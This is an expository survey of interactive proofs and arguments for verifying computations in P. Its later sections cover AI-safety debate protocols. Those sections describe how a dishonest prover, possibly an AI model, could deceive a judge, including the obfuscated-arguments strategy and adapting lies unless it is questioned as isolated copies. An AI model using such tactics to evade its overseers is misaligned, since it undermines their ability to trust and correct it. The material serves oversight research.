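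Until 2025, researchers commonly believed that computations of T steps cannot in general run in T^(1−ε) memory, for any constant ε > 0, which would have implied a no. For example, if some computations of n^2 steps needed n^1.98 memory cells, the answer would be no. Williams says that Sipser, and Nisan and Wigderson, assumed this belief in theorems about removing randomness from algorithms. In a *Scientific American* article quoted by MIT News, Mahdi Cheraghchi of the University of Michigan also said that many had thought so little space would not be enough.

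Williams's theorem refuted this belief for multitape machines, but a weaker version would still imply that the answer is no. If for every running time T there are problems that need at least T^0.1 memory, then a computation of n^11 steps could need n^1.1 cells, which is more than near-linear. Any other fixed exponent above zero would also work, given a long enough computation. No theorem rules out this weaker version, but the evidence for it is little more than the failure to find better simulations, and the stronger version had the same kind of support before 2025.

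Lipton (2011), in *We Believe A Lot, But Can Prove Little*, was more open to an improvement. Lengauer and Tarjan had shown that the pebble game could not get below about T/log T on certain graphs, but Lipton believed there was "a small loophole" because such graphs might never arise from Turing machines. The improvement eventually came from the Cook–Mertz algorithm instead.

The Cook–Mertz algorithm also weakened a proposed route to proving that P differs from L. Stephen Cook and four colleagues had introduced tree evaluation, a problem in P, and conjectured that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve it. On inputs of length N, the obvious method uses up to about (log N)^2 memory, but the Cook–Mertz algorithm needs only about log N · log log N. Williams reports "significant skepticism" about the conjecture as a result. Even if the conjecture is true, tree evaluation is not a candidate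 for a no, because its trees have at most about log N levels, so shallow circuits can evaluate them and the layer-by-layer protocol applies.

Opinions on whether P fits into a fixed polynomial amount of memory are much harder to find in print. Vasudevan expressed doubt in 2021 lecture notes that near-linear memory is enough for P, but that was four years before Williams's result. The remarks by Aaronson and Lipton are only about related classes, and Goldreich asks for evidence on both of his conjectures without deciding between them.

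### A limit on using batch proofs as components

Researchers have also found obstacles to extending the known protocols, and these can look like evidence for a no. One applies to protocols that repeatedly use a batch proof as a ready-made component, as those in the 2016 and 2025 papers do. Chen and colleagues point out that such protocols would need a "rate-1" batch proof to handle computations of more than n^O(log n) steps with a polynomial-time verifier. Such a proof uses almost exactly as much communication for k claims together as for one. The ratio has to approach 1, so a constant factor such as 2 is too much.

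As a rough calculation, suppose that each level of batching doubles the communication and that the prover cuts each computation into about a million pieces. For an input of a million symbols, a computation of n^(log n) steps, or about 2^400, takes 20 levels, which multiplies the communication by about a million, or roughly n. A computation of 2^8000 steps takes 400 levels, which multiplies it by about 10^120. If each level added only 1% instead, 400 levels would multiply it by about 53. Cutting the computation into more pieces reduces the number of levels but gives the verifier more configurations to read. Even with the best choice of pieces, the amount the verifier must read eventually exceeds every fixed power of n if the number of steps, T, grows faster than n^O(log n).

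Chen and colleagues say that a rate-1 batch proof seems challenging to construct, but they don't claim it is impossible. Their protocol batches claims about configurations directly, so this limit doesn't apply to it. They consider that approach more promising.

The limit also concerns computations far longer than those in P. For T = 10^18, cutting the computation into 256 pieces at a time takes about eight levels, and doubling at each level adds a factor of only 256. In general, this factor is 2^O(√(log n)) for a polynomial-time computation, which the liberal sense allows. A sufficiently good rate-1 batch proof might reduce it to a power of log n, which would help in the strict sense. But it would not shorten a configuration of 10^12 bits, and the length of the configuration is the main difficulty for computations in P that use a lot of memory.

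### Batching claims that have several witnesses

The other obstacle comes from *Batch Proofs are Statistically Hiding* (Bitansky, Kamath and colleagues, 2023), which studies batch proofs for problems in NP. A certificate for a claim in NP is also called a witness. For example, any valid schedule is a witness for the claim that a scheduling problem has a solution, and there may be many of them. The simplest way to prove t such claims is to send t witnesses. The paper defines a batch proof as one that needs much less communication, at most t^(1−ε) times a polynomial in the length of one witness, for some ε > 0.

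They show that any such proof must hide information about the witnesses. Suppose a prover has a million scheduling problems, each with exactly two valid schedules, and picks one schedule for each by tossing a coin. Its choices contain a million bits of information. If it then convinces the verifier with messages totaling only 10,000 bits, those messages contain on average at most a hundredth of a bit about each choice.

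This suggests a way to prove a single claim without revealing which witness the prover used:

1. The prover puts the claim at a random position among many other true claims whose witnesses it knows.
2. It tells the verifier all the claims and the chosen position.
3. The two parties run the batch proof on the whole collection.

The verifier is convinced that every claim is true, including the one at the chosen position, but what it sees is almost the same whichever witness the prover used for that claim. Proofs with this property are called statistically witness-indistinguishable. Bitansky and colleagues prove that if a problem in NP has a batch proof in which the verifier reveals all its coin tosses, it also has a proof of this kind. The difference between what the verifier sees with one witness and with another can be made smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial, though the honest prover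 may need some fixed advice that depends on the batch protocol.

Berger and colleagues discuss the theorem for batch proofs whose communication grows only by a power of log k when there are k claims. They read it as a sign that such proofs don't exist for all of NP, since it seems likely that some problems in NP have no statistically witness-indistinguishable proofs. Statistical zero-knowledge proofs, which satisfy a stronger secrecy condition, cannot exist for all of NP unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that extends NP, collapses to a fixed level. But Bitansky and colleagues regard the corresponding statement about witness indistinguishability as an open question.

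Even if that statement is true, it gives no reason to expect that the answer for P is no. A deterministic computation can take only one path, so a proof has no choice of witnesses to hide. Bitansky and colleagues call their own conclusion "meaningless" for claims with a unique witness, because the prover can just send that witness. Efficient batch proofs for such claims already exist, and the protocols for small-memory computations rely on the same uniqueness.

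*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an impossibility theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. But the theorem applies to computations that consult an oracle, an outside source of answers whose workings the protocol cannot use, while a problem in P has a program that both parties can read in full.

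## Does the obstacle vanish if the liar's computing power is limited?

The protocols for small-memory computations can't replace configurations with short fingerprints, because an all-powerful prover could find a false configuration with the right fingerprint. A prover with limited computing power may be unable to do this. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, every problem in P has a protocol that is secure against such provers, with a polynomial-time honest prover and a near-linear-time verifier, however much memory or depth the computation needs.

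These protocols are arguments, so they are guaranteed to be sound only against liars with limited computing power, usually modelled as polynomial-size circuits. They build on a kind of written proof that is sound against every liar, as long as nobody can change the proof once the verifier starts reading it.

### A long proof that the verifier barely reads

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed how to write, for any T-step computation, a proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. Researchers now call this a probabilistically checkable proof. For any constant ε > 0, the proof's length can be kept to at most about T^(1+ε), and checking it takes time equal to a fixed power of log T, with an exponent that grows as ε shrinks.

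The verifier must first encode the input with an error-correcting code, which takes near-linear time. Without this step, the proof could be about an input that differs from the real one in one symbol, and a verifier that samples only a few symbols would probably not detect the difference.

The proof starts from a record that lists, for each step of the computation, the program's internal state, the memory cell it visits, the cell's contents and the time of the last visit to that cell. To check the memory, one sorts a second copy of the record by the time of the last visit and compares each reading with what the program last left in that cell. The record contains no configurations, which keeps it short. For the program that works with a table of 10^12 entries, 10^18 lines of a few hundred bits each take up less than 10^21 bits, while a list of all its configurations would take up at least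 10^30.

A shallow circuit can check all the lines of the computation's record at once, even if the computation itself is deep. The layer-by-layer protocol could therefore verify the record if the verifier could afford the time for the last step, which is to evaluate the record's low-degree extension at a random point. That evaluation takes longer than the original computation. In a written proof, the prover has already written down the extension's value at every point, so the verifier can look it up.

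The proof also lists the prover's sum-check answers for every sequence of random numbers the verifier might choose. A false table might not contain the values of any low-degree polynomial, so the verifier also tests for this. The test of Babai and colleagues accepts tables with errors in up to 15% of their entries and recovers the correct value at any point from other values in the table.

Such a table could easily be too long for a polynomial-time prover. With T = 2^60, or about 10^18, an extension in 60 variables that each stand for one bit would need about 10^231 entries by their estimate, ignoring constants. They instead use fewer variables that each take more values. Six variables with 1,024 values each reduce the table to about 10^39 entries, and two variables with a billion values each reduce it to about 10^25. But the verifier would then have to read polynomials with a degree of about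 a billion, so a shorter proof takes longer to check. Later constructions are more efficient.

### Why the memory bound does not apply

The memory bound for interactive proofs comes from searching all conversations, one branch at a time. This search gives wrong answers for written proofs. Suppose the verifier reads entry 500 in two branches. The search may set it to 0 in one and 1 in the other if those values lead the verifier to accept. An interactive prover could answer this way because its answers can depend on the verifier's earlier questions, but a written proof has only one value for each entry. To enforce this, the machine would have to store the whole proof, which takes more than T memory cells.

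All of P therefore has written proofs with a near-linear verifier and statistical soundness. But the proof must stay fixed. The verifier can't store 10^21 entries, and if the prover stores them, it can change them after seeing the questions. Babai and colleagues noted that a program which computes the entries on request could cheat this way. They suggested asking a separate copy of the program one of the same questions, chosen at random, and rejecting if the answers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it difficult to guarantee over a network that the proof can't be changed.

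### Committing to the proof with a hash tree

Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, used a collision-resistant hash function to hold the prover to a single written proof. Such a function turns long strings into short ones, and no feasible computation can find two strings with the same result.

Barak and Goldreich (2008), in *Universal Arguments and their Applications*, describe the protocol message by message:

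1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends its description.
2. The prover writes the proof and places its entries at the leaves of a binary tree. It labels every other node with the hash of its two children's labels, and sends only the label of the root and the depth of the tree.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends them to the prover. They determine which entries the verifier wants to read.
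4. The prover sends those entries. For each one, it also sends the labels on the path up to the root, along with the labels of their siblings.

The verifier recomputes the hashes along each path and checks that they lead to the root it received in the second message. It then checks the entries as it would those of a written proof.

With eight entries, for example, the tree has three levels below the root. To reveal the sixth entry, the prover sends the fifth and sixth entries, the labels of the two nodes one level up, and the labels of the root's two children. The verifier checks that the first pair hashes to a label in the second pair, the second pair hashes to a label in the third, and the third pair hashes to the root.

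The paths remain short even for very long proofs. If the proof has 2^70 (about 10^21) entries and each label has 256 bits, revealing one entry takes 70 pairs of labels, or about 4.5 kilobytes. Revealing a thousand entries takes about 4.5 megabytes.

### How a successful liar would find a collision

Suppose a liar with limited computing power often convinces the verifier of a false claim. One could run the liar until it sends the root, then continue from that point many times, changing the verifier's coins each time. Each continuation reveals some entries of the supposed proof.

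If the liar always gave the same value for the same entry, its answers would form a written proof that convinces the verifier of a false claim too often, which contradicts the soundness of written proofs. The liar must therefore give two different values for some entry. Both paths from that entry end at the same root, so somewhere along the way two different pairs of labels have the same hash. Anyone who could run the liar could find this collision, but we assume that no feasible computation can.

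Collecting all the answers takes time proportional to the length of the proof, which is acceptable if T is a fixed polynomial in n. Barak and Goldreich also cover much longer computations, by looking for inconsistencies in one randomly chosen entry at a time. Their single protocol handles every program and time limit, and its verifier runs in time polynomial in the lengths of the program, the input and the written time limit. They argue that computational soundness seems unavoidable here, since statistical soundness would imply that a fixed polynomial amount of memory is enough for all of NP.

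### What the verifier gains and what it loses

Rothblum gives the running time of Kilian's verifier as n + poly(log T, κ), up to logarithmic factors. The security parameter κ sets the length of the labels, and a larger κ makes collisions harder to find. The running time doesn't depend on the memory S, so the program with the table of 10^12 entries is no harder to check than a program with the same T and very little memory.

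The bound can stay near-linear despite the security parameter κ. If the hash function is secure only against polynomial-time attacks, κ can be a small power of n, such as n^0.01, and poly(log T, κ) stays below n if that power is small enough. With a stronger assumption, κ can be a power of log n, which also makes the messages very short.

Goldreich points out that the method also covers randomised algorithms. Conversely, any problem with a doubly efficient argument has an efficient randomised algorithm, just as with proofs. So if collision-resistant hash functions exist, the problems with doubly efficient arguments are exactly those with efficient randomised algorithms.

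The verifier loses protection against an all-powerful liar, who could find collisions and give whatever answers the verifier would accept. The memory bound doesn't apply to arguments because a search through all conversations would also find this liar's strategy and wrongly accept the claim.

The assumption is unproved. It follows, for example, from the conjecture that factoring large integers is hard, but a new algorithm could refute that conjecture.

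### From four messages to one

Kilian's protocol takes four messages. With fewer, a prover could finish without waiting for the verifier, and other people might be able to check the proof later.

Two messages are enough if the verifier can hide its questions. A private information retrieval scheme lets a user fetch an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which one. The verifier can use such a scheme to send all its questions in hidden form. The prover answers without seeing them, which makes it hard for the prover to adapt its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues used a transformation by Kalai and Raz to turn the layer-by-layer protocol into a two-message argument, but the verifier's work still grew with depth. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum removed the dependence on depth in 2013 and 2014 with a two-message argument for all of P. Their scheme required private information retrieval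 with stronger than usual security, but Goldreich reports that later work needed only standard security.

To send only one message, the prover has to generate the verifier's coins itself without being able to choose them. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* adapts Kilian's protocol to do this by applying a hash function to the root of the tree. A prover that changes the proof to suit the coins also changes the root, which changes the coins. Micali proved this secure only in an idealised model, in which the hash function behaves like a random function that everyone can consult. No real function behaves this way, and some artificial protocols that are secure in the model are insecure with every real hash function.

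More recent one-message arguments avoid the idealised model by relying on the hardness of a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to solve a large system of linear equations modulo some number, where each equation is slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the system without the errors, but no efficient algorithm is known for solving it with them. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues, in *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, assume that even moderately exponential attacks on this problem fail. Their arguments cover uniform circuits of depth D, with a verifier that takes (n + D) · polylog(T) steps.

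Choudhuri, Jain and Jin removed the depth limit in 2021 with one-message arguments for all of P, again based on learning with errors. They mainly used a batch argument, which proves many NP claims with a proof about as long as one claim would need. Roughly, the prover commits to the whole computation with a hash tree and then proves in one batch that every step follows from the one before. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses a similar method for programs that query an oracle.

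Batch arguments can even achieve a rate of 1, which Chen and colleagues consider challenging for batch proofs with statistical soundness. In *Rate-1 non-interactive arguments for batch-NP*, an MIT thesis, the argument for any number of claims is only poly(κ) bits longer than a single witness, again assuming that learning with errors is hard.

*SNARGs for P from Sub-exponential DDH and QR* (Hulett, Jawale and colleagues, 2022) builds one-message arguments for long computations from two older problems in number theory instead of this problem. The verifier takes n · T^o(1) steps, where the exponent o(1) tends to zero as T grows. For polynomial T, this is near-linear in the liberal sense.

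### How little can one assume?

Nearly all of these arguments rely on assumptions at least as strong as collision resistance. Rothblum's July 2026 preprint needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Cryptographers often call one-way functions the minimal assumption of their field.

The weaker assumption has a price, since the verifier's time again depends on memory. The table compares some of the arguments above.

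| Protocol | Computations | Assumption | Messages | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian | any | collision-resistant hashing | 4 | n + poly(log T, κ), up to log factors |
| Jawale and colleagues | depth D | learning with errors | 1 | (n + D) · polylog(T) |
| Hulett and colleagues | any | two problems from number theory | 1 | n · T^o(1) |
| Rothblum | space S | one-way functions | polylog(T) | (n + S) · poly(log T, κ) |

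For the program with a table of 10^12 entries, Rothblum's argument is as unsuitable as the protocols with statistical soundness, but it improves on them when a computation's memory is about as large as its input. In his unconditional protocol, the verifier's running time is n + S multiplied by 2^O(√(log T)), which is near-linear only in the liberal sense. In the argument, this factor becomes a polynomial in log T and κ. If the one-way function withstands moderately exponential attacks, κ can be a power of log n, and the verifier is near-linear in the strict sense.

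### A tree that binds only honest roots

One-way functions are enough to build universal one-way hash functions, which are weaker than collision-resistant ones. An attacker trying to break a collision-resistant function sees the function before choosing both colliding strings. To break a universal one-way hash function, the attacker must choose the first string before seeing the function, and then find a second string with the same hash.

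Suppose a prover builds a hash tree with the weaker functions, using a separate random function for each level. The string at the leaves is fixed before the verifier sends the functions, and the true labels are computed from it. If the prover sends the true root and later reveals a false entry, the false path must meet the true one at some level, where a pair of false labels has the same hash as a pair of true labels. The true pair was determined independently of the function for that level, so the assumption rules out finding the false pair.

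A prover that sends a different root isn't restricted in this way. It can wait until it knows the functions, search for any two pairs with the same hash, build the tree above them, and later reveal either pair. Under the weaker assumption, such collisions may be easy to find. In Kilian's protocol the verifier doesn't know the true root, so it couldn't detect this.

Rothblum gets around the problem with the help of checksums. As in his unconditional protocol, the parties narrow down a claim about a table of configurations, and the prover first commits to the table with a checksum. Only then does the verifier send the hash functions. Together they determine a correct root for each row, the root of a tree over an encoded record of the computation that starts in that row. The prover sends a checksum of these roots as well. A dishonest prover now has two options, where k is the number of pieces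 into which the protocol cuts each computation:

- If it commits to wrong roots in many more than k rows, a random sample of one row in k probably includes one of them. The parties run the protocol for shorter computations on the sample to check its roots.
- If it commits to only a few wrong roots, the parties run the shorter protocol on all the rows. The few rows that survive probably have correct roots, so the prover can't lie about their records. The verifier asks it to reveal entries from these records, and an interactive proof of proximity then narrows the claim down further.

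The verifier doesn't know which option the prover has chosen, so it needs both checks. But neither check depends on the other's result, so a single call to the shorter protocol can do both. In the unconditional protocol, the second call depends on the first, so the number of calls doubles at every level. If each level cuts the computation into 60 pieces, a computation of 10^18 steps takes about ten levels, and the doubling alone would multiply the number of calls by about 1,000.

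### Why every such argument needs an assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so even Rothblum's argument is conditional. An argument is not also a proof if an all-powerful liar could fool the verifier but no polynomial-size circuit can. Goldreich's Theorem 1.6 shows that if such an argument exists, then some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits, which is also unproven.

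For the proof, we can assume that the prover sends one bit at a time. Let f be the function that maps the claim and the messages so far to a liar's best next bit.

A machine with polynomial memory can compute f by searching all conversations, this time for the bit that gives the higher chance of acceptance. If every problem in PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits, a polynomial-size circuit could therefore compute f. A liar using this circuit would do as well as an all-powerful one, so it would fool the verifier. This contradicts the argument's soundness against all polynomial-size liars, so some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits.

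Since every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits, the theorem also implies that P differs from PSPACE. This makes the assumptions very hard to remove. Suppose someone proved, without any assumption, that every problem in P has a doubly efficient argument with a near-linear verifier. If all these arguments were also proofs, the answer to the main question would be yes, and P would differ from PSPACE because of the memory bound. If at least one were not a proof, P would differ from PSPACE by Goldreich's theorem.

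## Does a second, competing prover remove the obstacle?

A second, competing prover removes the obstacle if one of the two provers is honest. Every problem in P then has a protocol in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier runs in near-linear time. This holds without any unproved assumption, however much computing power the dishonest prover has. But the verifier must either read only small parts of what the provers send or keep some of its questions hidden from them. Otherwise, the memory bound that limits single-prover protocols also limits those with two provers.

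### Settling a dispute by bisection

In cut-and-choose, the prover sends a midpoint and the verifier has to guess which half of the computation is false. Over many rounds, the verifier almost always guesses wrong at least once and misses the error. A second prover that has run the program can tell which half is false and choose it for the verifier. This is the simplest form of debate, in which one prover defends a result, the other disputes it, and the verifier judges.

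Suppose a program starts with the number 1. In each of 8 steps, it multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. The correct sequence is 1, 4, 13, 40, 21, 64, 93, 80, 41. The first prover falsely claims that the result is 71, and the debate might go as follows:

| Round | Steps in dispute | First prover's midpoint | True value | Half the challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
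| 1 | 1 to 8 | 21 after step 4 | 21 | second |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 63 after step 6 | 93 | first |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 64 after step 5 | 64 | second |

Only step 6 remains, which supposedly turns 64 into 63. The judge computes 3 · 64 + 1 = 193, keeps the last two digits, 93, and rejects the claim.

If the first prover is lying, the steps in dispute in every round start from a true configuration and end in a false one. Whatever midpoint the liar sends, this also holds for one of the two halves, and the honest challenger picks that half. After log T rounds, a single false step is left. If the first prover is honest and the challenger is lying, every step is correct, so the judge finds no error whichever halves the challenger picks. The judge tosses no coins, and the honest prover always wins.

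The next table shows how much the judge reads for three programs from earlier sections. Each program takes 10^18 steps and so needs 60 rounds. The table assumes that the laptop reads a billion bits per second.

| Computation | Memory | Bits the judge reads | Time on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300-bit number updated 10^18 times | 300 bits | 18,000 | under a millisecond |
| Row of a million cells, 10^12 rounds | 10^6 bits | 6 · 10^7 | 0.06 seconds |
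| Program with a table of 10^12 entries | at least 10^12 bits | at least 6 · 10^13 | at least 17 hours |

For the row of cells, the layer-by-layer protocol with a single prover takes about 41 days. For the program with the large table, 17 hours is far less than the 32 years the program would take to run, but it is too long to count as near-linear for an input of a million symbols.

Feige and Kilian determined in 1997 which problems a polynomial-time verifier can decide by questioning two competing provers with unlimited computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied competition to delegation with a protocol that gives a client the right answer as long as at least one of several servers is honest. They also built a prototype for Windows programs, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of their protocols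 is now used commercially.

This approach is called refereed delegation. The 2011 protocol uses collision-resistant hashing, which lets a server send the root of a hash tree instead of a whole configuration. For the table of 10^12 entries, 60 roots of 256 bits each take up about two kilobytes. But relying on hashing makes the protocol an argument, so it lacks statistical soundness.

### Doubly efficient debate

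In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems, and allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time but still allows its opponent unlimited power. The computation may also consult an oracle, which represents human judgement.

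Their first theorem covers any deterministic computation with time T and space S. Each honest debater takes O(T log T) steps, and the judge takes O(S log T) steps and makes a constant number of oracle queries. The protocol is the bisection described above. Each debater does little more than run the program, and the factor log T accounts for the extra steps needed to track the machine's position.

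Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the 2016 protocol for a single prover, whose verifier they say takes O(S² · polylog(T)) steps. (Goldreich's survey gives a weaker bound, with n^δ in place of polylog(T).) They note that the single-prover protocol is quite complex and doesn't work with an oracle. In 2023, nobody knew whether S² could be reduced to S for a single prover. Rothblum's 2026 theorem removes the square but leaves a factor of 2^O(√(log T)), so debate still has an advantage. With two provers, polynomial-time computations that use near-linear memory have a near-linear judge even in the strict sense.

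A second prover also fixes the simple circuit protocol that failed earlier, in which the verifier followed a random path from the output to the input and usually missed the lie. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets the provers choose the path. Suppose the circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and the first prover claims the output is 0 while the second claims it is 1. An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so at each AND gate the first prover points to an input that it says is 0. At each OR gate, the second prover points to an input that it says is 1. The path ends at a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up to decide the debate.

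If the true output is 0, the first prover can make sure that every gate on the path has the value 0. At an OR gate with output 0, both inputs are 0, so the second prover's choice doesn't matter. The same reasoning works in reverse if the true output is 1. For a circuit of depth D, the judge reads only D + 1 bits, and the provers don't need polynomials or finite fields.

### Why reading everything brings back the memory bound

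These protocols still depend on the computation's memory or depth. A short derivation shows why no debate can avoid this dependence for all of P if the judge runs in near-linear time, reads every message and hides nothing from the provers.

If the judge takes V steps, a machine can search all debates using about V memory cells, as it did with a single prover's conversations. The only difference is that, on the second prover's turn, the machine checks that every possible message still leads to a win for the first prover.

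If the judge tosses coins that both provers can see, the machine must also average over the outcomes. Rounding each average to about log V bits keeps the total error small and increases the memory to at most about V · log V.

A near-linear judge of this kind for every problem in P would therefore have the same consequences for memory and PSPACE as a single-prover protocol. For the program with a table of 10^12 entries, there would have to be an algorithm that solves the same problem with only a little more than a million memory cells.

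The published bounds agree with this derivation. For bisection, V is O(S log T), so the search uses only about log T times as much memory as the original program. A debate with a much faster judge would give an algorithm that uses less than S memory. In the circuit protocol, the judge reads about D bits, and a machine can evaluate a circuit of depth D in about D memory.

### Long messages that the judge barely reads

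One way to avoid the bound is to let a prover send a message too long for the judge to read in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this in a debate with cross-examination. The judge may read selected parts of the debate and question copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another.

In their second theorem, each honest debater again takes O(T log T) steps, but the judge takes only O(l · log T), where l is the length of an oracle query. The number of oracle queries is still constant. The judge's time no longer depends on memory or depth, so the theorem covers all of P. The protocol has three steps:

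1. The first prover writes out a transcript of the computation, with one symbol for each step.
2. The second prover names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step.

Without an oracle, each step depends on only a constant number of earlier entries. For a computation of 10^18 steps, the position of each entry takes 60 bits, so the judge reads a few hundred bits whether the program uses 300 bits of memory or 10^12. The judge must also know that the second prover has named the right entries. One solution is to rewrite the program to visit its memory cells in a fixed order, which increases its running time by a factor of about log T.

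The transcript, like a written proof, must not change after the second prover challenges a step. The judge can't store the transcript, but it can ask a different copy of the first prover for each entry. No copy sees what the others were asked, so the first prover can't adapt a lie to the challenge. If the first prover is a language model, the judge can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's context.

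The memory bound doesn't apply here for the same reason it doesn't apply to written proofs. The second prover chooses its challenge after seeing the whole transcript, so a machine that searched all debates would have to store the transcript as well.

### How few bits can the judge read?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure a debate by the number of bits the judge reads, counting both the input and the messages. For a circuit with s gates, log s + 3 bits are enough. One prover writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its value and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with 10^18 gates, this is about 63 bits.

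If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log n bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. The upper bound grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The paper's conclusion gives 20 as roughly the number needed for an input of this size, however complex the problem is, but that figure is only the lower bound.

It would be hard to prove that the judge needs much more than this lower limit. If some problem in P required log n + 6 bits, the upper bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n gates.

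The main theorem covers far more than P. The problems that a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string for each input length. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but for a problem in P the honest debaters only have to evaluate a polynomial-size circuit.

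An older theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) shows that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads only a constant number of bits from the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. That constant does not include the bits the judge reads from the input.

Because the judge reads so little, the memory bound is also very weak. A judge that reads b bits has at most about 2^b places where it might look, and the provers can leave out rounds that never matter to it. Searching through all debates then takes about 2^b memory cells. For b = 63, that is about 9 · 10^18 cells, more than the 10^18 steps of the computation, so the bound rules nothing out.

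### Questions that the other prover cannot hear

The other way to avoid the bound is for the judge to question the two provers over private channels, so that neither learns what the other was asked. This works even if the judge reads every message.

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, combined the layer-by-layer protocol with techniques from Feige and Kilian. For a circuit with s gates and depth D, their protocol exchanges about D^(1/r) · polylog(s) bits in r rounds, for any whole number r ≥ 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the row of cells with a depth of 10^12 needs about 10^12 bits with one round, 10^6 with two and 1,000 with four. With slightly more rounds, D^(1/r) falls to a power of log s, so the total communication is polylogarithmic in s.

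The honest provers run in time polynomial in s. If a program with very little memory can generate the circuit, the judge's work on the messages is also about D^(1/r) · polylog(s). As in the layer-by-layer protocol, the judge must also evaluate the input's low-degree extension once, which takes near-linear time. Every problem in P has circuits of this kind, so all of P has a two-prover protocol whose judge runs in near-linear time in the strict sense. The protocol has a small probability of error and doesn't assume that any problem is hard.

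A search through all debates fails here because it would let a prover's answers depend on questions the prover never heard. To prevent this, the machine would have to make sure a prover gives the same answer in all branches that look the same to that prover. Tracking these answers can take far more memory than storing a single debate.

Results about provers with unlimited computing power suggest how much secrecy can help the judge. If the judge's coins are public, a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, according to the *RG* entry on refereed games. If the judge can hide information and ask questions over polynomially many rounds, it can decide every problem solvable in exponential time.

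### The need for an honest and capable opponent

None of these protocols answers the original question, because an interactive proof must be sound even when the verifier has only a single, dishonest prover to talk to. In a debate, the judge depends on the honest prover to expose the liar. If both provers give the same false result, the judge has no dispute to settle. The honest challenger must also have enough computing power to repeat the calculation, so the running example needs two data centres.

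In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, proper incentives to debate, and a truthful model on one side. They are especially concerned about the last assumption, which they trace to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A truthful challenger may know that a claim is false without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Suppose that x is a 600-digit product of two large primes, but a dishonest prover claims that x is prime. The prover divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of x. A standard test quickly shows the challenger that x is not prime. But to pick the false interval, the challenger has to know roughly where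 a factor lies, and no known efficient method can find one.

If the provers halve the interval each time, about 1,000 rounds would reduce the 10^300 or so candidates to a single number. The judge would still have an easy job, checking one division at the end, and all the difficulty would be in the challenger's work.

This doesn't affect the debates for problems in P described above, because the challenger can run the whole computation and find the first wrong step. It becomes a problem when an argument summarises more work than the debaters can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

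In prover-estimator debate, the challenger instead estimates the probability that each part of the argument is true, and the first prover earns a reward only if it can point out an estimate that is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the challenger can spread its doubt over all the parts, leaving the first prover no clear error to attack. An honest challenger needs only somewhat more computing power than its opponent. However, an honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after an error in the main theorem.

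The stability condition makes this method poorly suited to checking an ordinary computation step by step. A claim about T steps is true only if both halves are correct, so small doubts about the steps add up. Under the theorem, the honest prover's guaranteed reward then falls to about 1/(2T). A further calculation from the theorem's bounds shows that the challenger would need more than T² operations to keep a liar's advantage below that reward, compared with about T · log T in ordinary bisection.

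## What if the computation consults a human or a database?

The open question about P concerns problems that a program can solve by itself. It doesn't cover a program that checks a contract by asking a lawyer about each clause, or one that answers a question by looking things up on the web. The known protocols for a single prover rely on the program's full description, but the parties have no such description of a lawyer's judgement and can only ask the lawyer.

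Theorists model the human or the database as an oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines an oracle as a fixed function, so the oracle's answer to a question can't depend on earlier questions.

A database could instead be part of the input, and then the original question would apply. But a near-linear verifier would have time to read the whole database, which is the work the proof is meant to avoid.

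### Protocols that work with every oracle

The layer-by-layer protocol has to evaluate gates on arbitrary elements of a finite field, not just on 0 and 1. For a NAND gate it uses the formula 1 − ab, but there is no formula for a gate whose output is a lawyer's answer. The lawyer can assess clause 17 or clause 18, but at a random point of the field the verifier would have to ask about something that isn't a clause. The written proofs behind Kilian's argument also turn the program's steps into polynomials, so they fail for the same reason.

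A protocol relativises if its guarantees hold for every oracle, as long as the prover and the verifier can both query it. Bisection in a debate relativises because it leaves a single disputed step, and if that step is an oracle query, the judge can make the same query.

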